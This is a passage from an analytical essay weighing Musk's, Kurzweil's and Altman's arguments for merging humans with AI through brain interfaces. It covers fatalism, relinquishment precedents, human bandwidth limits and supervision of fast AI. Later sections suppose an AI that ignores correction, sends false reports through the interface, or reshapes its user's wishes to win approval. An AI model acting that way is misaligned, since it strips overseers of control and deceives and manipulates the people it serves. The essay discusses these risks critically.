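People could also try to keep up with AI by changing their children's genes. When Urban asked Musk why he had gone into brain interfaces instead, Musk replied that "genetics is just too slow", because a child takes 20 years to become an adult and "we just don't have that amount of time". Changing children's genes would also do nothing for adults already alive. In 2017, Musk thought an interface for people without disabilities was eight to ten years away.

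Another reason follows from his premises, though he didn't mention it. A genetically enhanced genius would still communicate with AI by speaking and typing. If slow output is what makes AI separate from us, genetic enhancement would leave it about as separate as before.

The fifth premise concerns how many people get an interface as well as how soon. In the 2019 interview Musk said that neurosurgeons could never operate on enough people, so a robot would have to do the work, as in laser eye surgery. He wanted an interface "before the singularity, or at least not long after it". By "singularity" he meant the arrival of digital superintelligence, after which he expected events to become very unstable. Kurzweil uses the same word for the merger itself.

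### "Directionally correct"

Musk doesn't promise that the plan will work. When Urban objected that a person with an interface would still think far more slowly than a computer, Musk agreed. He said raising bandwidth by orders of magnitude would help but wouldn't solve every problem, and called the plan "directionally correct".

In August 2024 Musk guessed that Neuralink might reach a megabit per second in five years, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. That is ten thousand times his figure for the human peak but still only a millionth of his figure for computers. In 2019 he had said only that the chance of Neuralink letting people merge with AI was "above zero percent".

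Claiming only that merging with AI is directionally correct makes the plan easier to defend, but it also weakens the case for choosing it. Musk asked Urban why anyone would go in a different direction, yet he also supports safety research and regulation, which are directionally correct too. Anyone deciding where to put money and talent would have to compare how far each approach is likely to get, and whether that is far enough to keep humans safe.

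### Three different dangers

Musk moves freely between three fears, and merging would have to deal with each in a different way.

One danger is that AI escapes human control and acts against people's interests. Here Musk relies on the third premise, that an AI which is part of someone has no reason to turn on that person. He argues by analogy that the AI layer would serve the cortex just as the cortex, though far cleverer than the limbic system, already serves it.

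Another danger is that AI stays under control, but only a few people control it. Musk told Urban that there would be a problem if only one person were Superman and he had Hitler's personality. He proposes giving billions of people who have merged with AI a share in decisions about the future, so that no small group could dominate the rest. In the 2018 interview with Axios, he called this a "democratization of intelligence" that would prevent governments and large corporations from monopolizing it.

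The remaining fear is that AI will not harm people but they will no longer matter. Musk compared humans in that position to house cats, and added that this would be a good outcome. In Dubai he distinguished the "usefulness problem" from the "control problem", and said that a high-bandwidth interface "maybe solves" both. A merged person would stay useful because she would have the AI's abilities. By 2024 he had made the more modest suggestion that people might serve "as a source of will" for a superintelligence. On that view, people would provide the desires and the machine would do nearly all the thinking.

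Some of his examples fall between these fears. In 2018 he pointed out that gorillas and chimpanzees now survive in small parts of the world because one species of primate became much smarter than the others. Apes came into danger mostly because they had become irrelevant to human plans, not because humans hated them or set out to destroy them.

Either remedy could also be achieved without the other. If a dozen billionaires had excellent interfaces, they might be safe from rogue AI and remain useful, but they would make the monopoly worse for everyone else. A cheap, low-bandwidth implant could reach billions of people, but the AI would still be separate from them by Musk's own standard.

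Widespread implants also don't spread power unless each wearer controls the AI their implant connects to. A company that ran one AI for a billion users could change its behaviour for all of them at once. Губайловский's *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли* describes a Neuralink trial for people who have lost the ability to speak. One participant called up Grok, the AI from Musk's company, by thought and gave it a task. He also phoned his wife in a synthesised voice. This clearly helps patients, but extending the arrangement to billions of people would put the interface and the AI under the same owner, which is close to the monopoly Musk warned about.

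### How his reasons have changed

In 2016 Musk talked mostly about keeping up with AI. By 2017 he also feared that it would become "other" or that a few people would monopolise it, and he raised the risk of monopoly again in 2018. His early plans included medical uses. He told Urban that the first devices would treat brain damage from strokes and cancer surgery, and later help people with paralysis or failing memories.

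When Neuralink presented its technology in July 2019, Musk said the company would treat serious illnesses and, in the end, "secure humanity's future as a civilization relative to AI", as Axios reported. He warned that "This is going to sound pretty weird" before predicting symbiosis with AI, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink says it’s ready for brain surgery* (2019). On the Lex Fridman Podcast that year, he described the medical uses as "steps to address the existential risk" from digital superintelligence. In 2020 he still gave "join 'em" as Neuralink's mission statement.

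The emphasis shifted once Neuralink had patients. After the first implant in January 2024, Musk wrote that the initial users would be people who had lost the use of their limbs, and asked his followers to imagine Stephen Hawking communicating faster than a speed typist. Fortune (2024) reported that the company's mission was to "restore independence and improve lives". By January 2026 it had a more ambitious mission, quoted by Clarke (2026) for Sky News, to restore autonomy to people with unmet medical needs and "unlock new dimensions of human potential". Neither mission statement mentions a threat from AI.

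Talk of enhancement also grew. The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026) covered remarks circulating online in June, in which Musk reportedly promised "superhuman cybernetic abilities". This is weak evidence of what he said, because nobody had verified an accompanying quotation that compared the technology to Christ's miracles. According to Priyadarshini's *Elon Musk says Neuralink’s brain implants could help people with paralysis* (2026), he returned to medical uses in October, presenting the implants Telepathy for paralysis and Blindsight for blindness.

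Yet Musk never dropped the defensive reason. In the 2024 interview he said that Neuralink's long-term aspiration was to improve symbiosis between humans and AI by increasing bandwidth. Musk Wiki quotes him as saying that faster output could "better align collective human will with AI". He gave much the same reason on China Central Television on 23 September 2026, saying that any technology that speeds up human communication would improve the alignment between people and machines. He also repeated a comparison from 2024, that for an AI working at a trillion bits per second, talking to a person is like a person talking to a tree. 快科技 adds that he admitted present devices fall far short of the bandwidth he has in mind.

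The defensive reason has therefore faded from Neuralink's mission statements, but Musk still gives it when he discusses the long term. Regulation may explain part of the difference. The United States Food and Drug Administration approves an implant only if its benefits far outweigh its risks. Kenneth Shepard, who works on brain interfaces at Columbia University, told Axios in 2019 that medical devices were much more likely to pass than implants for healthy people. A company that needs approval therefore has good reason to talk about paralysis. A focus on medicine fits Musk's account of it as a first step, but it would fit equally well if Neuralink were simply a medical company whose founder talks about larger ambitions.

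Musk's account of the danger has changed more than his remedy. In 2017 he said that slow communication would make AI more likely to turn on people. In the 2026 interview he said that even a friendly AI, willing to serve, would find people too slow. Akhbarona's *ماسك* (2026), relaying Sky News, reported the same starting point. A helpful AI that finds people tedious mainly threatens their usefulness. That may be a good reason to develop interfaces, but it is a much weaker reason to hurry than the fear of extinction. Also in 2026, he suggested that humanity could succeed by spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, which wouldn't require anyone to merge with it.

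### Building the AI himself

Musk also builds the technology he wants protection from. In 2017, OpenAI and Neuralink were parts of one plan. He had co-founded OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory that promised to share its discoveries, so that many people would have powerful AI at about the same time. Neuralink would connect those people to the AI. He told Urban that AI would produce outcomes that large numbers of people wanted "to the degree that it is linked to human will."

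Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months, and that July he announced his own laboratory, xAI, which makes Grok.

With xAI, Musk offered a different theory of safety. In the 2024 interview he said that the most important thing for an AI is "adherence to truth", even when the truth is politically unwelcome. He described xAI's mission as understanding the universe. This theory implies that a separate AI can be safe if it has the right character, which is hard to reconcile with the third premise. If training can give a separate AI good goals, people don't need implants to be safe from it. Otherwise, Grok is an example of what he warned Urban about. Musk could consistently reply that honesty reduces the danger and merging reduces it further, but separateness would then be one risk among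 several, and the case for merging would depend on how much risk remained with honest AI.

In August 2026, Musk told staff at the coding company Cursor that AI will inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that SpaceX must therefore build it before other companies do. SpaceX, which now runs his AI work, had bought Cursor for $60 billion. In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, which draws on a report in The Information, Landymore (2026) objects that if nobody will be able to control such an AI, it shouldn't matter who builds it first. Landymore adds that Musk didn't even argue that only his company could be trusted to build it safely.

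Musk could answer that parents lose control of their children but still influence who they become, and that whoever builds the first uncontrollable AI might likewise settle its character while they still can. His emphasis on truthfulness suggests that he believes something like this. But it would help only if the first builder had better judgement than its rivals, and in 2017 Musk thought that nobody should have to rely on that. He told Urban that a philosopher king would be fine but that most dictators turn out to be "quite horrible".

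His AI work also makes the deadline in the fifth premise harder to meet. He told Urban that superintelligence shouldn't get too far ahead of the interface, and any advance he makes at the frontier brings superintelligence closer. He can reply that other companies would build it anyway, so his work hardly changes the date, but every laboratory can make the same excuse. Musk helps to make his second premise true by running one of the few laboratories that compete at the frontier.

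## Whether a merger can be both inevitable and necessary

Musk argues that people need to merge with AI, and Kurzweil predicts that they will. Many people claim both. D. Scott Phoenix, an AI entrepreneur, told his audience at TED 2026 in Vancouver that they would all one day decide to get a brain chip, according to an article shared by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026). He said they would hold out for a while, as they had with smartphones, and then give in, because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with." If he is right, it isn't clear why anyone needs to argue for merging.

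### Inevitable, likely and necessary

A merger is inevitable if it will happen whatever anyone chooses. It is likely if the evidence, including evidence about what people will probably choose, makes it highly probable. It is necessary for a goal, such as human survival, if nobody can achieve that goal without it.

None of these claims follows from another. Most London commuters will probably take their usual route tomorrow, but any of them could go a different way. A patient may need a new kidney to live and have little chance of getting one. The sun will eventually swell and scorch the Earth whatever anyone does, and nobody needs it to. An inevitable event can even be unlikely on the evidence people have, like the impact of an asteroid that no astronomer has spotted. (Someone who calls an event inevitable, though, has to think it likely as well.)

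None of them shows that merging would be good, either. Something can be certain and still be bad, as the scorching of the Earth is. A necessary step is worth taking only if the end justifies what is lost by taking it, and even then the step may be a misfortune. Someone with gangrene may be right to have a leg amputated without thinking it good to lose a leg.

An event can be both inevitable and necessary. The sun will rise tomorrow whatever anyone does, and the wheat harvest depends on it. If merger were inevitable in the same way, Musk could be right that people need it, but he would have no reason to urge it on them because it would happen anyway.

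### The idle argument

Ancient philosophers knew this problem as the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero reports it in *On Fate*, which the website Logic Museum publishes in Latin and English. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If your fate is to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If your fate is not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call a doctor.
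3. Your fate is one or the other.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, believed that fate governs everything, so he needed an answer. He rejected the opening premise. He said that some outcomes are simple. If Socrates is going to die on a certain day, he will die then whatever he does. Other outcomes are fated together with the actions that produce them. Even if Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he can't do it without an opponent. Recovery can also depend on an action, in which case calling the doctor is as fated as getting well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* adds that even if earlier causes have settled that a patient will recover, it can still be true that she would have died without treatment.

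Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, thought Chrysippus's reply missed a deeper problem. He argued that if earlier causes settle everything, then nothing is in our power, including whether we call the doctor. Chrysippus had shown that effort can be useful, but not that people are free to withhold it. But this objection applies to every human action and has no special bearing on brain implants. The usefulness of effort is what matters to someone deciding whether to work for or against a merger.

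Kurzweil expects merger to come and advises a company that hopes to bring it closer. If he regards merger as a simple outcome, like the date of Socrates's death, he should expect it to come without his help. His work could then affect only when it comes, what form it takes and who makes money from it. Those may be good enough reasons to do the work, but they give him no reason to persuade the public that merging should happen at all.

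Suppose instead that merger is like Milo's match. Then his work makes sense, because somebody has to design the interface, pay for it, approve it and agree to use it. But every one of those people could refuse. Anyone who says merger will happen is then predicting that enough of them won't refuse, which makes it a claim that merger is likely rather than inevitable. That prediction needs evidence about what people will choose, and charts of computing power are not evidence of that. Phoenix made this kind of prediction in his talk. He described a series of decisions, each of which someone could make differently, and expected them all to go one way.

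Talk of inevitability can also influence those decisions by persuading people who might have objected that objecting is pointless. Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, describes something close to this in himself in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). In the 1980s he read Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which imagined machines that build things atom by atom, and it gave him "a sense of calm". He thought such progress was perhaps inevitable, so he would reach Drexler's utopia in due course and might as well enjoy himself in the meantime. When he reread the book more than ten years later, he was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on the dangers.

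### Joy's case for giving some technologies up

Joy began to worry partly because of Kurzweil. The two met in a hotel bar in 1998, where Joy heard him say that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Joy felt sure it understated the dangers. He raised the problem with his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, who answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

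Joy most feared technologies whose products can copy themselves. He named genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, and Kurzweil's merger would need at least the last two. He wrote that a self-copying machine or germ, unlike a bomb that explodes once, can spread without limit after a single accident or attack. Making one would not take rare materials or a large factory, so a small group could do it. He rejected building defences, partly because a nanotechnological immune system for the planet might attack the life it was supposed to protect. He also rejected escape into space, which would leave most people behind. That left "relinquishment", limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

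Joy cited biological weapons as proof that relinquishment was possible. The United States gave them up unilaterally, reasoning that they took enormous effort to create but that others could then copy them easily. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy admitted that commercial technologies would be much harder to police than military ones. He wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

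His precedent is less reassuring than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then ran an enormous secret germ-weapons programme. Still, the treaty changed a good deal, since no government today openly claims the right to have such weapons.

Kurzweil, in *Promise + Peril* (2000), replied that he shared Joy's fears but not his remedy. He argued that nobody could give up a field as broad as nanotechnology, because it was "simply the inevitable result of a persistent trend toward miniaturization" and thousands of projects with different aims contributed to it. Giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for a company or a nation. A ban would also drive the work underground, where terrorists might end up with a monopoly on it. He did accept "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not build anything able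 to copy itself in the natural environment. He thought his disagreement with Joy was about how broad relinquishment should be.

By that standard, merger looks like something people could give up. Miniaturisation is a trend across all of engineering, but a device that feeds AI output into healthy brains is one particular product. A country could refuse to license it and still keep its nanotechnology, AI and medical implants. The fear of underground work is not very persuasive here either. A secret laboratory could do terrible harm with one pathogen, but Kurzweil's forecast depends on a legal market, because secret clinics could not equip most of humanity with implants and keep them supplied with servers, repairs and software updates.

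His economic objection is stronger, and Vernor Vinge had already made it forcefully in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did much to popularise the word "Singularity", which he used for the arrival of superhuman intelligence by any route. He wrote that work towards it would go on even if every government were in deadly fear of it, because each advance in automation brings such an advantage that "forbidding such things merely assures that someone else will get them first."

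Vinge describes a situation that nobody can stop alone but that everyone could stop together. Similarly, when the front rows stand up at a football match, everyone behind them has to stand too, and one spectator sitting down doesn't fix this. Stopping a merger would require countries to agree on limits and enforce them, which Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, doubts they could do. *Humanity's Next Leap*, his early 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, argues that hard limits on AI would commit governments to using violence anywhere in the world to control software that costs nothing to copy. Governments could otherwise put every AI data centre under one global institution, or destroy them all. Ball also argues, according to a summary by the Alexander Hamilton Institute, that restrictions would reward any country that declined to adopt them.

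Ball's point about enforcement is a good one for AI, but it is weaker for implants. Somebody has to manufacture them and, with current designs, a surgeon has to insert them. A government can control surgery even if it can't control what people download.

### Cloning and edited genes

Human cloning is one of two biological comparisons that are closer than germ weapons, because both involve changing people and have possible customers. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. Dozens of countries forbid it, and few of the scientists who might be able to do it want to try.

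Restraint over heritable gene editing, which makes changes that children pass on to their own children, has been less complete. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The US Congress had barred the country's drugs regulator in 2015 from considering applications to try heritable editing. By 2025 a few American start-ups were raising money for research on edited embryos, so the restraint may not last. But years after He Jiankui showed it could be done, clinics still do not offer it.

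These cases count against the idea that competition makes every useful technology unstoppable. China jailed the scientist whose work had given it a chance to lead the world in editing embryos. The cases also show that a rule can still work after someone breaks it. Both Kurzweil's forecast and Musk's plan depend on enormous numbers of people getting implants. If governments treated merger as they have treated gene editing, a few people might merge illegally, but too few for Kurzweil's forecast to come true or Musk's plan to succeed.

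The comparison is imperfect, and most of the differences make merger harder to restrain. An adult who wants an implant can consent to the experiment, unlike a cloned or edited child. An implant that made an office worker faster would put pressure on her colleagues within weeks, whereas a clone gives its parents no advantage over their neighbours and an edited child takes 20 years to grow up. A clone is also easy to define, but an implant that lets a paralysed man type may be almost the same device as one that lets a healthy man type faster. A government that wanted to allow only the first would have to regulate the device's purpose rather than the device itself.

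Restraint is therefore possible, so merger isn't inevitable. Merger could still be likely if somebody builds an interface that gives healthy people an advantage at a risk they will accept. The advantage would have to be large and quick, since cloning and gene editing have lacked such an advantage.

### Vinge's hope for a safer route

Vinge thought that superhuman intelligence would come if it was possible at all, but that people might still choose how to set it off. "We are the initiators," he wrote, comparing its arrival to an avalanche, since small things trigger even the largest one. One choice was to put more work into intelligence amplification.

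He thought it would be easier, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in the human brain, so adding to it should take less understanding than building a mind from nothing. He reckoned that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed computer tools for artists and chess tournaments for teams of humans and machines. Such teams did play, and for some years they could beat the best chess programs, but the programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little.

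Vinge was less hopeful about connecting computers directly to the brain. He thought a link of 100 bits per second was feasible, because people could learn to use it even if the electrodes missed their exact targets, and that it would help stroke patients a great deal. The optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but this would require a huge web of very precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast channel to those the brain already has would be much harder still. He suggested that the channel might have to be present while the brain was forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos. If he was right, adult brains are poorly suited to either Kurzweil's extra layers or Musk's fast link, and Musk would face the same 20-year wait that made him reject genetic engineering.

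Vinge had hoped that his discussion of merging humans with AI would "yield some clearly safer approaches", but he wrote that he was sure only that his proposals might give people more options. He thought that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". He also thought that millions of years of evolution have made humans treat competition as deadly, so a mind designed from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced person.

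He did think amplification offered humans a part in what came next. In the best outcome he could imagine, humans would become their own successors, and their memory of where they came from would temper any injustice. That is a reason to prefer merging to being replaced, but it doesn't make merging necessary for survival. Even in that future, he doubted that a mind that had grown for thousands of years would feel much for the person it had once been.

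### Altman's two arguments

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argues in *The Merge* (2017) both that merger is coming regardless and that people need it. He claims that it began a few years earlier, with phones controlling what people do and when, social media feeds controlling how they feel, and search engines controlling what they think. People then improve the algorithms that are changing them, he says. "This probably cannot be stopped," he writes, because science eventually achieves whatever the laws of physics allow. He is certain that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces will all arrive unless humanity destroys itself first.

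He then turns to why people should want a merger. If two species both want to dominate the planet and only one can, they will come into conflict, so it would be better to have "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else." A merge is therefore "probably our best-case scenario". His guess is that humans have two possible futures. They can work out what a successful merge looks like, or they can serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to a bigger one.)

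Altman uses "merge" for different things in the two arguments. He thinks nobody can stop people's growing entanglement with their phones and feeds, but the merger he hopes for is a union in which humans and AI look after each other. His evidence for the entanglement suggests that it won't necessarily lead to that union and could even prevent it. He found himself "extremely addicted to the internet", says that he is angry and unhappy more often than he used to be, and expects "attention hacking" to be his generation's equivalent of the sugar epidemic.

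On a charitable reading, Altman's essay is consistent because it claims that some kind of merger is bound to happen, but that only effort will make it a good one. That would explain why he writes of a "successful" merge and ends by calling for worldwide coordination. Chrysippus answered the idle argument in the same way, with calling a doctor playing the role that coordination plays here.

But on that reading, the inevitable part of the essay doesn't support the hopeful part. And if the world can coordinate well enough to merge successfully, it might also be able to slow AI down, or to build AI that is safe without merging. Altman doesn't consider either. His principle about science doesn't rule them out, because it sets no date, and a merger meant to prevent a conflict with superhuman AI has to happen before the conflict. If no one cloned a human for another 500 years, that wouldn't refute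 the claim that human cloning will happen "eventually".

The argument that a merger is necessary is also vague. A merger could be the best outcome without being the only tolerable one, and Altman's case for necessity depends on his guess that humans would otherwise fade away. He also allows that a merge could mean electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". It is hard to judge whether survival depends on a merger when the term could mean either.

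By 2025 Altman was claiming much less. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he still expects that "the merge happens slowly", and thinks that fast brain-computer interfaces might be among the wonders of the 2030s. But he expects many people to go on living much as they do now, while "at least some people will probably decide to 'plug in'." To make superintelligence go well, he proposes that the industry first solve alignment and then make the technology cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country holds too much of it. Neither step involves merging, which suggests he no longer believed that humanity had to merge or fade away.

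### What the two views borrow from each other

Kurzweil's case for merger is supposed to rest on hope, but he sometimes relies on fear. His promise that AI will extend us instead of competing with us is most comforting to readers who think it might otherwise compete with them. When he told Joy that giving up technology would be economic suicide, he was warning about the danger of falling behind. Such warnings can persuade people who don't want a bigger mind. But they fit badly with his claim that merger is welcome, because competition could push everyone into merging even if it left them all worse off, just as a whole football crowd can end up standing without anyone getting a better view.

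Musk borrows Kurzweil's confidence that technology cannot be stopped, but he can apply it only to AI, not to merger. People would not need to merge with AI if they could stop it, and Musk would not need to press for merger if it were just as certain as AI. He therefore has to explain why competition guarantees AI but not merger. A reasonable explanation is that software spreads as soon as someone writes it, while implants need surgery and years of trials. But anyone who accepts this has to give up Kurzweil's assurance that the interface will be ready in the 2030s.

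Ball draws on both views in one essay. He writes that it is "a question of when, not if" brain-reading technology will reach ordinary consumers, and that humans "may well lose our primacy if we do not try" to keep up with AI. Most of his examples are devices worn outside the body, such as headbands that monitor fatigue, and he allows that a breakthrough in user interface design might be enough. He could easily be right that such devices will sell, but that would not show that anyone will merge with AI, or that merging would keep humans in charge. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether the technology will let people keep pace.

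Ball thinks each person has a right to decide whether to merge, but worries that the right may be worthless, because people who merge are likely to outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so". Although he is deeply sceptical of regulation, he concludes that governments will probably have to protect the people who opt out. If they can, the competition that was supposed to make merger unavoidable is partly under human control, and how many people merge would depend on how much protection the others get.

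### From Altman's essay to Merge Labs

In January 2026 Merge Labs announced that it would build brain-computer interfaces without putting implants into brain tissue. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) reports that the company raised $252 million according to Bloomberg and $250 million according to TechCrunch. The investors included OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital and the technology billionaire Gabe Newell. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that Altman co-founded the company in a personal capacity. The Financial Times had reported in August 2025 that he would not invest his own money in it.

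Merge Labs' name recalls Altman's 2017 essay, but its stated purpose doesn't. The company's hiring page says its long-term mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability ..." Its launch text, which appears in Live Forever Club's *Merge Labs*, mentions restoring lost abilities, supporting healthier brain states, deepening human connection and helping people create "alongside advanced AI". Neither passage mentions rival species or humanity fading away, and creating alongside AI is different from merging with it.

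OpenAI's reason for investing is even more modest. It expects interfaces to give anyone a natural way to "seamlessly interact with AI". Someone who does this is still using a tool, however good the connection. OpenAI also sells AI, so it would have a commercial reason to want the interface even if merging did nothing for human survival.

Neuralink's mission statements also no longer mention the threat of AI, and Neuralink and Merge Labs describe their long-term goals in similar words. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse* quotes Neuralink's goal as "more closely connecting biological and artificial intelligence". But Musk still makes the defensive argument in interviews. Altman's plan for superintelligence no longer depends on a merger, which makes it harder to see Merge Labs as a project to save humanity. His company may succeed on its own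 terms if patients recover lost abilities and customers enjoy its products, whether or not anyone needed to merge with AI.

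## Whether a closer connection would make AI safer

Musk's case depends most on the premise that AI is dangerous because it is separate from people. He wants a fast link to keep AI from becoming "other", which could mean at least three things. A connected AI might obey people's commands sooner. It might learn what they want from richer signals than words and clicks. Or it might be part of the person, so that no separate AI could turn against them. Evidence for one of these often doesn't support the others.

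Each way a closer connection might make AI safer depends on further conditions. Faster commands help only if the AI obeys them and the person can tell in time what needs stopping. Richer signals help only if brain activity reveals people's goals better than their behaviour does, and if the AI then pursues those goals, even in situations unlike its training. Merging with an AI is safe for a person only if her own values govern the combination, and safe for everyone else only if those values are decent, since a tyrant could merge with an AI and use it to harm others.

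### Faster commands

A faster connection to an AI wouldn't make it safer if its training still determines how it acts on instructions. For example, a household assistant might cancel its owner's fire insurance because she told it to cut spending. With a brain implant, she could give the same instruction in a fraction of a second, but the assistant would then cancel the insurance sooner.

A defender of interfaces can reply that speed helps people correct an AI, and this is a good reply if the AI accepts correction. A driver, for example, stays on the road by constantly making small adjustments, and would soon crash if she could turn the wheel only once a minute. But Musk's greatest fear is an AI that doesn't accept correction. Such an AI could ignore commands or send false reports back through the same fast channel. Commands protect people only if the AI is aligned well enough to obey them,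 and in that case a keyboard already provides much of the protection, because a command such as "stop" is very short.

The remaining problem, as Musk described it in 2026, is that an AI might be willing to obey people but find them too slow to wait for. Whether an implant would help depends on what makes people slow.

### How fast people think

Musk, who once put human output at 10 bits per second, thinks the limit is in output, because people think faster than they can type. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024), neurobiologists at the California Institute of Technology, arrive at about the same number but think the limit lies in thought itself.

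"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" estimates how many different actions a person could take in a given time, counting only the differences that matter to the task. In typing, hitting a key harder doesn't count, because the text stays the same. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters a word and about one bit a character, that is 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, which suggests that finger speed isn't what limits them.

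To separate perception from movement, Zheng and Meister considered people who solve Rubik's Cubes blindfolded. A cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, or roughly 2^65, so specifying one takes 65 bits. In 2023 Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds studying the cube before he covered his eyes. He therefore took in about 11.8 bits per second (65 ÷ 5.5). Competitors tend to divide their time about equally between looking and turning, but turning would take far longer if their hands were the bottleneck.

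Zheng and Meister found rates of the same order in many other tasks:

| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's Cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

People think at about 10 bits per second, while their eyes and other senses collect about a billion bits per second, a hundred million times as much. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck. He and Zheng call the belief that they are "the Musk illusion". At 10 bits per second, a person could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, and so feels able to have them all at once. They predict that Musk's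 brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that he could just as well use a telephone.

The exact number is disputable, since their table spans a factor of ten. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gathers other estimates, including 52 bits per second for cognition and a maximum of about 40 for conscious processing. But a rate of 50 bits per second instead of 10 makes little difference to someone who wants to keep pace with a machine whose rate Musk puts at a trillion.

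Another criticism is that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. In a published comment, the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski objected that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, illustrates how much movement could add. If a body has 14 major joint groups, each with ten possible positions, recording its posture ten times a second takes about 465 bits per second. Yet Paradromics concedes that the findings seem to upend the idea that input and output are what limit humans, even though it has a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Supervising an AI is a conscious task, so the criticism does little to support Musk's case.

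A more serious objection is that every measurement so far has involved people using ordinary bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, allows that a faster stream of plans or meanings might exist inside the brain, and leaves its speed to be settled by experiment. Even the cube solvers had to memorise what they saw, so their rate could reflect the limits of memory. But Jiang doubts that the stream is faster by orders of magnitude. Mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet their rhythms have much the same timing, perhaps because they all control muscles that work at similar speeds. A brain that evolved to run a body may have had no use for producing plans a thousand times faster than the body could act on them.

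Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering" may get past the limit. That is a guess, but Musk's argument requires a large store of thoughts that people currently have no way to express, and nobody has found one.

Nick Bostrom had raised a similar doubt about input in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that the eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and that the visual cortex is very good at making sense of them. More data would not make people think or learn much faster unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that interpret it, which make up almost the whole brain. Anyone who could build that upgrade could build a human-level AI, and would have no particular reason to put it in a skull. Bostrom also expected surgical risks to put healthy people off. Implants have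 improved a great deal since 2014, but mostly for patients who have lost an ordinary channel for receiving or sending information, while his argument concerns people with working eyes.

### One reviewer and a hundred decisions a second

Bits per second are a poor measure of supervision, because a supervisor needs only one bit to approve or refuse something and spends the time working out which to do.

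Suppose an AI makes 100 decisions a second, and a person needs two seconds to judge one and another two to type her verdict. She can check 0.25 per cent of the decisions. An implant that sent her verdicts instantly would raise that share to 0.5 per cent, but no further improvement to the link could raise it again, because she would still need two seconds to judge each decision. Jiang expects interfaces in general to follow this pattern, with real gains at first and smaller ones later, as the limit becomes how fast a person can form and confirm a judgement.

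There are other ways to review more of the AI's decisions. The AI could wait for its reviewer to judge each one, but it would then run 200 times slower, and a company racing its competitors would be tempted to remove the wait. Two hundred reviewers could judge every decision, but not if the company ran a million copies of the AI. The reviewer could approve general rules instead of single decisions, as managers do. Software could also pick out the serious decisions for her. If one in 200 is serious and the software always finds it, she can review every serious decision, but she then relies on software that is separate from her and has to be trustworthy anyway.

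All of these work with an ordinary screen. An interface would add something only if it shortened the two seconds by improving the judging as well as the reporting. That would require something like Kurzweil's extra neocortex, not just a faster output channel.

### Influence in the other direction

An AI that can make its conclusions feel like a person's own thoughts can also change the wishes it is supposed to follow. If its developers train it to win its user's approval, it could succeed by serving her well or by making her easier to please, and a direct connection to her brain might make the second much simpler. She could not reliably detect the change, because she would be relying on judgement the AI had altered.

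People could also misuse a closer connection. Erler and Müller warn that a malicious outsider could hijack an interface and use it to harm the wearer or other people. They also note that a company could design an AI adviser to nudge users towards choices that suit the company. Users can check advice from a phone against what friends or experts say, but this is harder when the advice feels like their own opinion.

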